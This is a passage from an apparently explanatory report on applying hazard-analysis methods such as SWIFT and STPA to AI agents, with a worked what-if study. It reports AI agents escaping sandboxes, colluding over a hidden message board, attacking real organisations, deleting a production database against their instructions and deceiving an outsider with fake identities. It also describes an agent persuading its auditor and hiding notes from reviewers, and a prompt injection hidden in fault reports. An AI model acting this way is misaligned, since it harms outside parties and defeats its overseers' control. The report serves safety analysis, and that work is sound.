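Koessler and Schuett left out HAZOP and FMEA because they regarded them as traditional hardware techniques that may be too simple for AI's complex interactions. They left out SWIFT because they thought it was similar to the fishbone method, which produces a diagram and, in their view, offers more freedom because it has no predetermined guidewords. They rejected plain what-if analysis because the fishbone method includes it implicitly and provides more structure. They did not cite the lack of a design decomposition as a reason for excluding either SWIFT or what-if analysis.

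In the fishbone method, a team writes an undesired event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws categories of causes as bones, and keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" The event might be a model avoiding shutdown while researchers are evaluating it. One of the team's questions is whether there are moments when nobody is watching the model, such as during a change of shift. A SWIFT team could easily have asked the same question.

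The two methods are less alike than the exclusion suggests. A fishbone diagram starts with an event that somebody has already identified and works back to its causes. A SWIFT usually starts with a failure and works forward, so it may reveal an event nobody had listed. The difference in freedom is also smaller than Koessler and Schuett imply, because SWIFT leaders can choose their guidewords and the fishbone method uses categories too. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that a team that leaves out an important category will miss the causes that belong there, and a SWIFT prompt list has the same limitation.

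Several elements of SWIFT also appear separately among the ten techniques Koessler and Schuett chose. Scenario analysis works forward to possible futures, taxonomies can serve as prompt lists, and checklists are used to judge risks in frequent, routine decisions. Because Koessler and Schuett chose one representative from each group of similar techniques, SWIFT's absence is weak evidence that it doesn't work for AI. That evidence is weaker still for an ordinary product such as a voyage planner, since they were concerned with catastrophes. They also say that none of these techniques is sufficient, and that companies must also evaluate models for dangerous capabilities.

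*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called structured techniques for analysing risks in advance often necessary but "not yet widely used" for AI.

### A diagram of control instead of a diagram of parts

STPA replaces the missing drawing with its diagram of controllers and the feedback each one receives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a company's process for releasing a language model, in which one controller is an automated "policy engine" that checks the model's outputs against company policy. People can draw this diagram without knowing what any part of the network does.

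For each control action, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

- doesn't take it;
- takes it in the wrong circumstances;
- takes it too early or too late;
- continues for too long or stops too soon.

If the voyage planner had six control actions, the analysts would have 24 prompts, four for each. One action is the captain's approval of the plan. The captain might approve an unsafe route, approve a good one after the tide has turned, or keep relying on an approval after the weather has changed. The analysts then look for reasons these errors could happen. For instance, if the screen shows only the route, the captain can't tell that the model used last year's chart. SWIFT has no rule that would lead a team to examine the feedback to the captain in this way.

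The diagram raises some questions that analysts can't answer from it alone. Leveson explains that each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. In ordinary software, analysts may find this picture in the program's variables. If the planner is a neural network, they can note that it might act on an outdated picture, but they need an experiment to find out when and how often it does. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, also treats opacity, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs as special challenges.

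Koessler and Schuett also describe STPA as time-consuming to learn and apply, and advise starting with bow tie analysis and keeping STPA for complex issues. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes than other methods, but others dispute this, and it may instead find different ones. Some questions also need other methods, because the system that analysts draw for STPA may include only parts over which the organisation has some control. A forged port notice comes from outside, and a SWIFT team would probably think of it when considering external influences.

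A company could therefore run a SWIFT on the whole voyage, then use STPA for the few actions in which the model's output can move the ship. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers with no structured method also start small, with one or two people applying STPA to a single threat, and decide whether to extend it once they know the costs and benefits. The paper also urges developers to state in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis method they use, so that outsiders can judge their claims about risk.

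## What have hazard analyses of AI systems found so far?

Published SWIFT studies of AI products are hard to find, and there may be none. A search for SWIFT in PubMed, the main database of medical research, finds the warfarin comparison by Potts and colleagues but nothing about AI. Papers on AI risk mention SWIFT, but Ziosi and colleagues only describe it, and Koessler and Schuett explain why they left it out. Shipping companies and robot makers may have held SWIFT workshops without publishing the results.

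Some researchers have applied HAZOP, FMEA and STPA to AI systems, and others have asked teams to imagine how an AI product might affect its users. Most of these studies were meant to show that a method works on AI at all. Few compare the method's findings with those of another method or with real incidents, so they are better evidence of the kinds of hazard each method identifies than of its coverage.

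### Hospital software in England

In England, the standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to analyse the hazards of their products, and DCB0160 places a similar duty on the hospitals and other organisations that use them. Both would presumably apply to an AI tool that writes up a doctor's consultations.

The best-documented example concerns ordinary software. Habli and colleagues used their hazard analysis tool on electronic prescribing, partly to satisfy DCB0160 (then numbered SCCI 0160). Thirteen people took part: three consultants, two nurses, two pharmacists, two safety engineers, two researchers and two engineers from the supplier. They held eight workshops, including one for planning.

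The hospitals already had maps of the prescribing process, but many came from the supplier's templates and contained steps such as "right click for more options". The team redrew the maps to show what clinicians decide and do, then linked the steps to 18 functions of the software and to four settings, from inpatient wards to the community.

The prompts were similar to those of a healthcare SWIFT. The team started with five types of hazard (the wrong medicine, dose, route, time or patient) and added a sixth for allergies. It combined each type with five kinds of failure: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. Applying "omission" to the choice of medicine gave "medication not prescribed when intended". Some of the 30 resulting prompts were redundant. Signing a prescription late, for instance, was already covered by omission.

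The team found no significant new controls to recommend. Most of the controls it listed already existed, such as training and supervision. Habli and colleagues argue that the analysis was still worthwhile because it showed which existing controls mattered. For example, the software makes it hard for doctors to type a prescription as free text instead of choosing from a list, and the analysis showed the team why the hospitals should monitor how often doctors type one anyway.

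That is a reasonable defence, but the result has two possible explanations. The hospitals may already have had good protection, or the team may have thought only of hazards that the hospitals had already dealt with. A comparison with incident reports could have helped to show which is right, but the study does not describe one.

The team also had trouble rating risks. If a doctor prescribes a medicine to which the patient is allergic, the usual result is a mild rash or nothing, but occasionally the patient dies. One severity rating and one likelihood rating can't describe both outcomes. The clinicians also included errors of medical judgement when they rated the risk of a wrong medicine, although the study covered only the risk that the software added.

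Other hospitals' hazard logs have more basic faults. In an earlier review of the logs for 20 health IT systems, Habli and his co-authors found that the hazards were rarely specific to the system and its clinical setting, and that many entries confused a computer failure with a danger to patients. A log for an AI note-taking tool could easily have the same faults. Staff would know what to check from an entry like "the note omits a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned", but "the AI makes an error" would be useless to them.

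*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes hazard analyses of AI for diagnosis. Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP and derived safety requirements from the hazards they found, and Jia and colleagues also started from HAZOP. According to the paper, other researchers concentrate on properties of the AI itself, such as robustness, and this does not fully deal with how clinicians and the AI work together on a diagnosis.

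### A HAZOP that goes inside the network

The most direct attempt to apply HAZOP to a neural network is *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022). It covers an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and YOLO, a network that locates objects in images, to find a dock and park itself. The analysis replaces the usual engineering drawing with three levels, divided into 11 nodes in total. The top level is a diagram of how information flows through the vehicle, the second is the steps by which developers build the network, and the third is blocks of layers inside the network. The table gives an example or two from each level.

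| Level | Node | Deviation | Possible result | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Camera data on its way to the network | No action | The vehicle moves erratically | A separate acoustic guidance system |
| Development | Labelling the training images | Wrong label | The network's predictions are less accurate | Check the labels |
| Development | Collecting data | Attacked | Someone has contaminated the training data | Check where the data came from |
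| Inside the network | Extracting features from the image | Wrong extraction | The network gives wrong outputs | Use methods that trace an output back to particular layers |

Qi and colleagues kept several HAZOP guidewords but changed their meaning, so that "more" refers to the amount of data instead of water. They also added new ones. "Perturbed" means an attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" means nobody can label part of it.

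The rows for the vehicle are the most useful. The acoustic system would help if the camera broke, lost its connection or was in muddy water. The rows for the inside of the network are mostly advice that would suit almost any image classifier, such as using more layers or choosing a suitable learning rate (how much the weights change at each training step). No row identifies a type of underwater scene that this network would misread. Naming a block "feature extraction" lets the analysts apply a guideword to it, but does little else.

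Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is subjective. Their method can trace a cause from one level to another only if the analysts happen to use the same or related guidewords on both. They also sketched a diagram of probabilities linking the levels, with illustrative numbers. They did not compare the hazards they listed with the vehicle's actual failures.

### Two methods on one image generator

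Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to the same AI product, which is rare. The product was a system that turns written descriptions into pictures for professional artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. One researcher then led all the analyses, with comments from three colleagues, and spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage of the product's life.

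The table gives the results for two of the three stages. The remaining stage was the artists' use of the finished product.

| Stage | Starting point for FMEA | Failure modes | Starting point for STPA | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | Six filtering steps | 22 | Four control actions | 22 |
| Combining the image model with its filters | Three functions | 14 | Six control actions | 16 |

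Both methods revealed a problem the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. The filter that removes text in other languages might also remove new English words, including those that particular social groups use. The finished system would then respond poorly to artists from those groups.

STPA also found failures between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements might not tell the product team which data to filter until it was too late to build the filters. One row of the FMEA gives a missing requirement as a cause, but no row covers the message between the teams, because sending a message isn't a filtering step.

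The similar totals are weak evidence about which method is better. The same researcher used the same notes for both, so an idea from one analysis could easily turn up in the other. At the warfarin clinic, where different people used each method, the two lists differed widely. The STPA count of 22 is also incomplete, because two of the six control actions in the data stage were not analysed.

Rismani and colleagues checked whether the literature or the media had already reported the problems they found. That check shows which findings are new, but not what they missed. They probably missed something because of where they set the boundary of the analysis. The data stage began after the company had chosen its source data, so it excluded the decision to train on artists' own work, a decision many artists object to. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis,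 where they might have questioned the boundary.

Rismani and two co-authors followed this study in 2024 with *From Silos to Systems*, where they wrote that there had been surprisingly little practical work on hazard analysis of whole AI systems.

### An AI agent with access to its developer's code

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius analysed an AI agent that a company uses for its own research. The agent can run experiments, edit the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. A less capable model checks its work and passes suspicious results to a human auditor. The danger is that the agent will send valuable code out of the company.

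Mylius listed six kinds of loss and chose one to analyse, the theft of intellectual property. Of 18 hazards, he concentrated on the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. In his diagram, staff, software and AI models are all controllers. He found several unsafe actions for most of the controls and worked out possible causes for four of them.

| Unsafe action | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The safety team delays shutting down the agent after an attempted theft | Managers want to finish urgent research, and the security staff lack the authority to insist |
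| A command to wipe the agent's memory does not work | The software has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory has gone |
| The auditor approves malicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it |
| The agent keeps notes for itself in ordinary files | Reviewers don't look for a pattern of small, frequent changes |

Only the second cause is a conventional fault. The others involve pressure on staff, persuasion, and an agent using its normal permissions for another purpose. An analyst who listed components and asked how each could break might well overlook them.

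Mylius compared his results with an outline safety case that Korbak and colleagues published for the same set-up, and found causes that the outline did not address. This is weak evidence in favour of STPA, since the outline was not meant to be complete. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and he did not try another structured method on the same scenario. He also worked from a published description instead of a real company's system, and recommends a trial that uses information from developers.

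One example he cites does involve real incidents. Two Google engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA of a Google service's reliability and found defects. According to Google, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That study concerned conventional software, and the engineers judged the benefit with hindsight. AI developers could likewise check whether an earlier analysis would have prevented their own past incidents.

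### Workshops that ask "what happens next?"

The published study most similar to a what-if workshop on AI is *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026). It describes ten sessions with 54 participants, in which teams considered either a companion chatbot or an AI that allocates kidneys for transplant.

Some teams used the Futures Wheel. They wrote the widespread use of the AI at the centre of a page, asked "what happens next?", and added three rings of consequences. Others imagined what a particular person affected by the AI would see, hear, think and feel. The rest brainstormed freely. None of these methods needs a diagram of the system, and a team with no technical knowledge can start at once.

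The Futures Wheel could miss hazards because a team adds a consequence to the first ring only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. In a SWIFT, the team at least records a concern on the log sheet, even if only one person has it.

Some teams could call on an AI assistant, and others worked without one. The counts for the two groups were:

| System | Type of idea | With AI assistant | Without |
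|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Risks | 96 | 80 |
| Companion chatbot | Benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Companion chatbot | Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 |
| Kidney allocation | Risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney allocation | Benefits | 33 | 27 |
| Kidney allocation | Ways to reduce risks | 59 | 29 |

Govers and colleagues report that teams with the assistant produced 48 per cent more ideas about the chatbot. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and ways to reduce risks. The teams listed only 20 per cent more risks for the chatbot and 10 per cent more for kidney allocation. The paper reports 22 per cent more ideas for kidney allocation, but that figure matches the increase in benefits alone. The increase across benefits, risks and ways to reduce risks is 41 per cent.

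The difference between the two systems may matter more to a SWIFT leader than the effect of the assistant. Without the assistant, teams listed 80 risks for the chatbot and 42 for kidney allocation. Most participants were educated people with experience of AI, and anyone can imagine a lonely person talking to a chatbot, but far fewer people know how a transplant service works. Govers and colleagues noticed that the kidney teams ran out of ideas, and think that a team's knowledge of the subject limits how much an assistant can help. A transplant surgeon or a patient on the waiting list might have helped those teams more than the assistant did.

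Five experts rated the plausibility of the ideas on a five-point scale. The chatbot risks scored 3.86 with the assistant and 3.56 without it. The kidney allocation risks scored 3.70 and 3.65, too close to count as a difference. People thought more about long-term and societal effects, while the assistant's risks mostly concerned what the model could do. These ratings don't measure how many risks a team missed, and the study did not compare the lists with known incidents.

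Participants generally wanted to think of their own ideas before consulting the assistant, as SWIFT teams do before consulting a checklist. They used it mainly when stuck or short of time. One participant warned that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

### Tools that prompt developers to imagine harm

Other researchers have built tools for developers working alone. *RiskLens* (2026) describes AHA!, a 2023 tool that uses language models to write examples of how an AI product could harm particular groups of people. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that works while a developer is writing the instructions for an AI application. It shows reports of past incidents relevant to the application, then builds a tree whose four layers are the developer's instructions, possible uses, the people affected, and the harms to them.

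Suppose a developer is writing instructions for summarising patients' letters. One branch of the tree might lead to a GP's surgery, then to an elderly patient, then to a summary that leaves out a drug warning. The tree serves the same purpose as a SWIFT prompt list, because it makes the developer consider people and uses that the instructions don't mention. Developers can also add and edit branches, which *Farsight* treats as a way to teach them to spot harms on their own.

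Looking for similar incidents works best for familiar products. An application unlike any before it will have few close matches, and those may mislead the developer.

Later tools have broadened the search for hazards. *RiskLens* describes ExploreGen, which suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act, and BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tries memorable stories of harm on developers who think "responsible AI" is irrelevant to their work. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight tools for assessing the impact of AI and found that all were designed for individuals, so a developer using one alone has nobody to point out that a supposed safeguard doesn't work.

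*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which each team filled in one of three well-known impact assessment forms for an imaginary product, either a general video chatbot or a version that interviews job applicants. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms. Because the products were imaginary, nobody could check the teams' answers against what happened later.

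### What developers say about their own methods

Hazard analysis has not spread far among AI developers, partly because few rules have required it. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) cites research suggesting that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis, which is why it is more common in aviation, carmaking, finance and healthcare. The English prescribing study fits this pattern because a standard required it. Thirteen people took part in that study, while the FMEA and STPA studies of AI were demonstrations by a single researcher or a small group.

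Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, had earlier interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI. They described FMEA and STPA to the interviewees, whose first impression was that the methods could provide useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Only two of the 30 were engineers, and the interviewees were responding to a description, so engineers who had tried the methods might have answered differently.

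The largest developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they plan to manage severe risks. In September 2025, Mylius found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Some of those workshops may have been good what-if analyses, but outsiders can't tell because the frameworks don't say what the experts asked or which prompts they used. ASEMS requires British defence projects to record that kind of detail.

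Outsiders can also use incident records to check what companies have considered. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the same labels to companies' risk disclosures and to 1,901 AI incidents. The labels cover who suffers the harm, what kind of harm it is, and whether it arises from the AI's capabilities, from the way people interact with the AI, or in society more widely. A SWIFT team could label the rows of its log sheet in the same way and look for kinds of incident that no row covers.

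## What would a what-if study of an AI agent look like?

The what-if study below is an illustration. Its company, team and test results are invented, but the 2026 incidents used to check it are real.

The company supplies voyage-planning software to shipping companies. It uses 20 copies of a coding agent to repair faults in the software. The agent is an AI model that can run programs, use the internet and change the company's files.

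### Scope and intended behaviour

The leader starts by describing the design intent. When a customer reports a fault, an agent corrects a copy of the program, tests the correction and hands it to a programmer, who decides whether to use it.

The normal operating conditions come next. Each agent works in its own sandbox, an isolated computer from which it can reach only approved websites, and issues a command about every five seconds. Together, the 20 agents issue about 240 commands a minute and produce 60 corrections a day. Two programmers divide the corrections equally and spend ten minutes checking each one, so each programmer spends five hours a day checking.

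These numbers can be used to estimate the consequences of a what-if question, as the pumping rate was in the fuel transfer. If the company doubled the number of agents, each programmer would have ten hours of checking a day and would probably start to skim. If the duty engineer took ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the agents would issue 2,400 more commands in the meantime.

The study covers the agents, the sandboxes, the program, the live chart database and the staff who check the work or respond to alarms. It leaves out how the supplier trained the model and how ships' officers use the planner. The recorder writes both exclusions on the log sheet.

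The team has seven members: an outside leader, a recorder, one of the programmers, the engineer who runs the sandboxes, the duty engineer, a customer support worker who reads the fault reports, and a red-teamer who has tested other agents.

### A prompt list for agents

Most of DNV's ten categories adapt easily. The table shows how.

| Category | Adapted from | What the team looks for |
|---|---|---|
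| Instructions and data | Material problems | Tasks that are unclear, impossible or malicious; false or hidden text in what the agent reads |
| Tools and permissions | Equipment malfunction | Tools that fail, and tools that let the agent do more than its task requires |
| Human error | Operating errors | Mistakes by people who set tasks, grant access or check the work |
| Environment not as assumed | External effects | Differences between the agent's real surroundings and the description of them |
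| Several agents interacting | None | Agents that copy, help, mislead or obstruct one another |
| Monitoring failure | Analytical or sampling errors | Missing records, missed alarms, and alarms that nobody acts on |
| Change of model | Utility failures | A supplier that withdraws, alters or replaces the model |
| Effects on outsiders | Loss of containment; environmental release | Harm to people and organisations that never agreed to deal with the agent |
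| Emergency shutdown | Emergency operations | Ways in which stopping the agents could fail or cause harm |
| Unspecified | Process upsets of unspecified origin | Anything else |

Text is the agent's raw material, and some of it is dangerous, as some chemicals are. The model is like a utility because an outside supplier provides it. A power failure is easy to notice, but a supplier's change to the model may not be, because the model can still appear to work normally.

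### Where the checklist items come from

The leader can fill in the checklist for each category from public collections of incidents and risks. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, which brought its incident numbers up to 1618. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger monitor, which held about 17,629 entries in roughly September 2026. That total is a poor measure of how often AI causes harm, because the OECD compiles the monitor from news articles and counts hazards as well as incidents. One entry from September, for example, concerns a warning about AI by China's spy chief.

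Other collections list risks instead of events. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. A team that spent one minute on each would need almost 29 hours, so the leader has to choose which risks to discuss. Copying a single framework to save time would be a mistake. When the repository was first released, MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of its compilers worked, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30 per cent of the risks found across all of them. The true gap is probably larger, because that figure leaves out risks that appear in no framework.

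A leader can narrow the search by type of incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports along five taxonomies. The tool's developers were still comparing eight models with expert reviewers, so a leader should read the reports before relying on the labels.

Investigators' questions are another source of prompts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that when an agent misbehaves, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants to know whether the agent took steps to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The leader can rephrase each of these as a "what if" question.

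### The log sheet

The log sheet has an extra column, "how we know", which shows what the team's answer rests on. It has four possible entries:

- **Design fact:** somebody has checked a setting, a contract or a piece of ordinary software, and the recorder adds the date.
- **Test:** somebody has tried it, and the recorder adds the number of trials.
- **Past incident:** it has happened to someone with a similar arrangement, which shows that it is possible but not how likely it is.
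- **Unknown:** some important part of the answer is a guess.

A written specification doesn't count as a design fact until somebody has checked that the running system matches it.

| Category | What if... | Consequences | Safeguards | How we know | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data | a fault report contains hidden orders to the agent? | The agent sends the company's code to a stranger | A filter removes suspicious text | Test: code left the sandbox in 3 of 300 trials | R1: Improve the filter, and let agents that read outside reports send nothing out |
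| Tools and permissions | the agent deletes the live chart database? | Ships receive no chart updates | A written instruction not to delete data; backups in the same account | Past incident | R2: Give the agents no access to live data or backups |
| Human error | a programmer approves a correction without reading it? | A wrong depth reaches a ship | A second programmer reads changes to depth calculations | Unknown | R3: Measure how many faults the programmers catch |
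| Environment not as assumed | the sandbox can reach the whole internet? | The agent interferes with other organisations' computers | Network settings | Unknown: nobody has tried | R4: Try to reach outside sites before each run |
| Several agents interacting | agents on separate tasks leave messages for one another? | One agent's mistake or bad idea spreads to the rest | Separate sandboxes, but one shared store of software | Unknown | R5: Run one agent at a time until the company has separated the stores and tested the result |
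| Monitoring failure | the duty engineer sees an alarm and lets the agents continue? | The agents issue 240 more commands a minute | The engineer's judgement | Past incident | R6: Pause the agents automatically after a serious alarm |
| Change of model | the supplier releases a new version? | Earlier test results may no longer apply | The company chooses when to switch | Design fact: setting and contract checked 1 October | None |
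| Emergency shutdown | someone stops the agents halfway through a job? | Programs that the agents started may keep running | A stop button | Unknown | R7: Hold a drill |

No row covers unspecified problems. None covers effects on outsiders either, because the team dealt with the main ones under the earlier categories. The recorder should still enter both headings.

A result in the "how we know" column isn't necessarily reassuring. The hidden orders succeeded in 1 per cent of trials. If an attacker sent 100 reports containing such orders, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

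The row on deleted data is based on an accident in April 2026. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task, and PocketOS, which makes rental management software, had a 30-hour outage. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the agent's credentials gave it broad access, the system asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

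The invented company has the same two safeguards, an instruction and nearby backups. A duty engineer could not step in fast enough either, because the agent issues a command every five seconds and could do the same damage with its first or second. R2 therefore removes the agent's access.

### What to do with an unknown

An "unknown" entry should lead to a test or to a limit on what the agents may do. The company can check in a few minutes whether the sandbox blocks outside access by trying to reach an outside site from inside it. If the attempt fails, the engineer replaces "unknown" with the result and the date, then repeats the check before the next run because settings change.

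The shutdown drill doesn't take much longer. The engineer starts 20 agents on harmless jobs, presses the stop button and, a minute later, checks for anything still running.

To find out how carefully people check corrections, the leader can plant 20 known faults among a month's corrections and count how many the programmers catch. Even if they catch all 20, they could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such faults, by the same calculation used for successful trials of a model. The company might then decide that a ship should never rely on a depth calculation that only one person has checked.

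Messages between agents are much harder to test for, because the behaviour may depend on how many agents are running, how long they work and how hard their tasks are. A short trial with three agents and easy tasks could miss it. The team therefore recommends running only one agent at a time and states the conditions for lifting that limit. The company loses most of the agents' output under the limit, so managers have a strong reason to pay for the separate stores and the longer test.

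Some failures are too rare for a modest test to reveal. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If every run had the same chance of this, about 1 in 23,500, a tester who ran 300 trials would have only a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing it. But four of the six runs came from the same scenario, so a tester who happened to choose that scenario would have had a better chance.

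If the possible harm is severe and no affordable test would settle the question, the limit should stay. The log sheet should name the person who can lift it, or the limit may lapse when a customer wants a repair in a hurry.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI companies reported in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests of how well the models could attack computer systems. A rough way to check the method is to ask whether a what-if team would have raised each of these problems beforehand.

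In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI was testing several models in sandboxes that it intended to keep off the internet. The agents got online and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

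Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that they point out any removal that was important to their conclusions.

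The incidents that Anthropic disclosed had a simpler cause. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In one test, the models couldn't reach their fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

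Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The efforts to interfere with real people and organisations failed, and the institute cautions that its test design partly explains them.

The table sorts the main events by whether a team would probably have asked the right question. The judgements in the last column are guesses, but DNV and the Ministry of Defence wrote their lists of headings for plants and ships, so nobody can have adjusted the headings to fit AI agents.

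| What happened | Question that would have raised it | Nearest heading in the older lists | Would an ordinary team have asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests had an internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular didn't know about | What if the test environment is not isolated? | Loss of containment | Yes |
| An agent deleted a company's live data and backups | What if the agent deletes the wrong thing? | Operating errors | Yes |
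| OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the test continue | What if nobody acts on an alarm? | Emergency operations | Yes |
| OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products | What if the usual safeguards are off? | Opening discussion of failed controls | Yes |
| An invented company shared its name with a real one | What if the target's name belongs to someone? | External influences | Yes |
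| Agents with impossible tasks attacked other systems | What if the agent can't do the task? | Unspecified upsets | Yes, but probably with the wrong answer |
| Models treated real systems as part of an exercise | What if our own instructions are false? | Operating errors | Perhaps |
| A model invented identities to put pressure on an outsider | What if the agent deceives someone? | None | Perhaps |
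| Hundreds of separate agents cooperated in an attack | What if the agents start working together? | Unspecified upsets | Probably not |

### Questions that were easy to ask

Anthropic lists carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began as one of the measures that could have prevented its incidents. The earliest incident dates from April, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed it until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

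According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), a Google model broke into three companies in May and a Meta model broke into one, also during tests that Irregular ran. People at these companies may well have asked whether the environment was isolated and accepted the specification as the answer. This is why the "how we know" column requires a dated check.

Someone did ask whether the invented company name was real. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff usually check whether an invented name belongs to a real company or website, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. A log sheet would have listed the question and the safeguard and looked complete. Asking what would happen if the check failed would have helped more, since the answer depended on whether the sandbox was really closed.

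The alarms at OpenAI are a similar case. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to the test and to agents using a shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. A what-if study would have listed the on-call staff's judgement as the only safeguard in that row, which might have led the team to ask for a rule.

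OpenAI has since adopted one. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. At the invented company, 20 agents would issue 7,200 commands in that time. The rule suits an attack that develops over days, but it is far too slow for an accident like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems.

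A team could also easily have asked about the missing safeguards. OpenAI had turned them off to measure what the models could do, and relied on the sandbox instead. In its own experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Even without these results, a team that listed what remained once the safeguards were off would have seen how much depended on the sandbox.

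### Questions that were hard to ask

A SWIFT team would probably have treated each OpenAI agent as a separate unit, because OpenAI had designed the test that way. The older prompt lists have no heading for identical parts that begin to cooperate. The closest is DNV's catch-all category, which includes disturbances from connected systems, but to apply it here the team would have had to suspect a connection that was not in the design.

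Even someone who suggested the attack on Hugging Face in a what-if study would have struggled to explain the agents' reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to provide information for the others. They also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. The agents were wrong about the scoring, so the attack could not have improved their results.

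The impossible tasks show how a team can ask a good question and get the consequences wrong. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to join in. A team that asked "what if the agent can't do the task?" would probably have answered that it would fail and waste some computing time, without foreseeing the discussions. The invented company could therefore include impossible tasks and long runs in its test.

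Anthropic's false instruction that the models had no internet access would have been easy to overlook as a hazard because it looked like a safeguard. However, it gave the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. When evidence suggested the computers were real, the oldest of the three models continued its attack, another reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

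The deception of outsiders came to light in October, when, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5 had created fake identities to press a person to accept malicious software during the AI Security Institute's test. The ministry's marine list includes sabotage and vandalism, but only as acts by people who attack the ship. A team working from it might never consider that the system under study could mislead a stranger.

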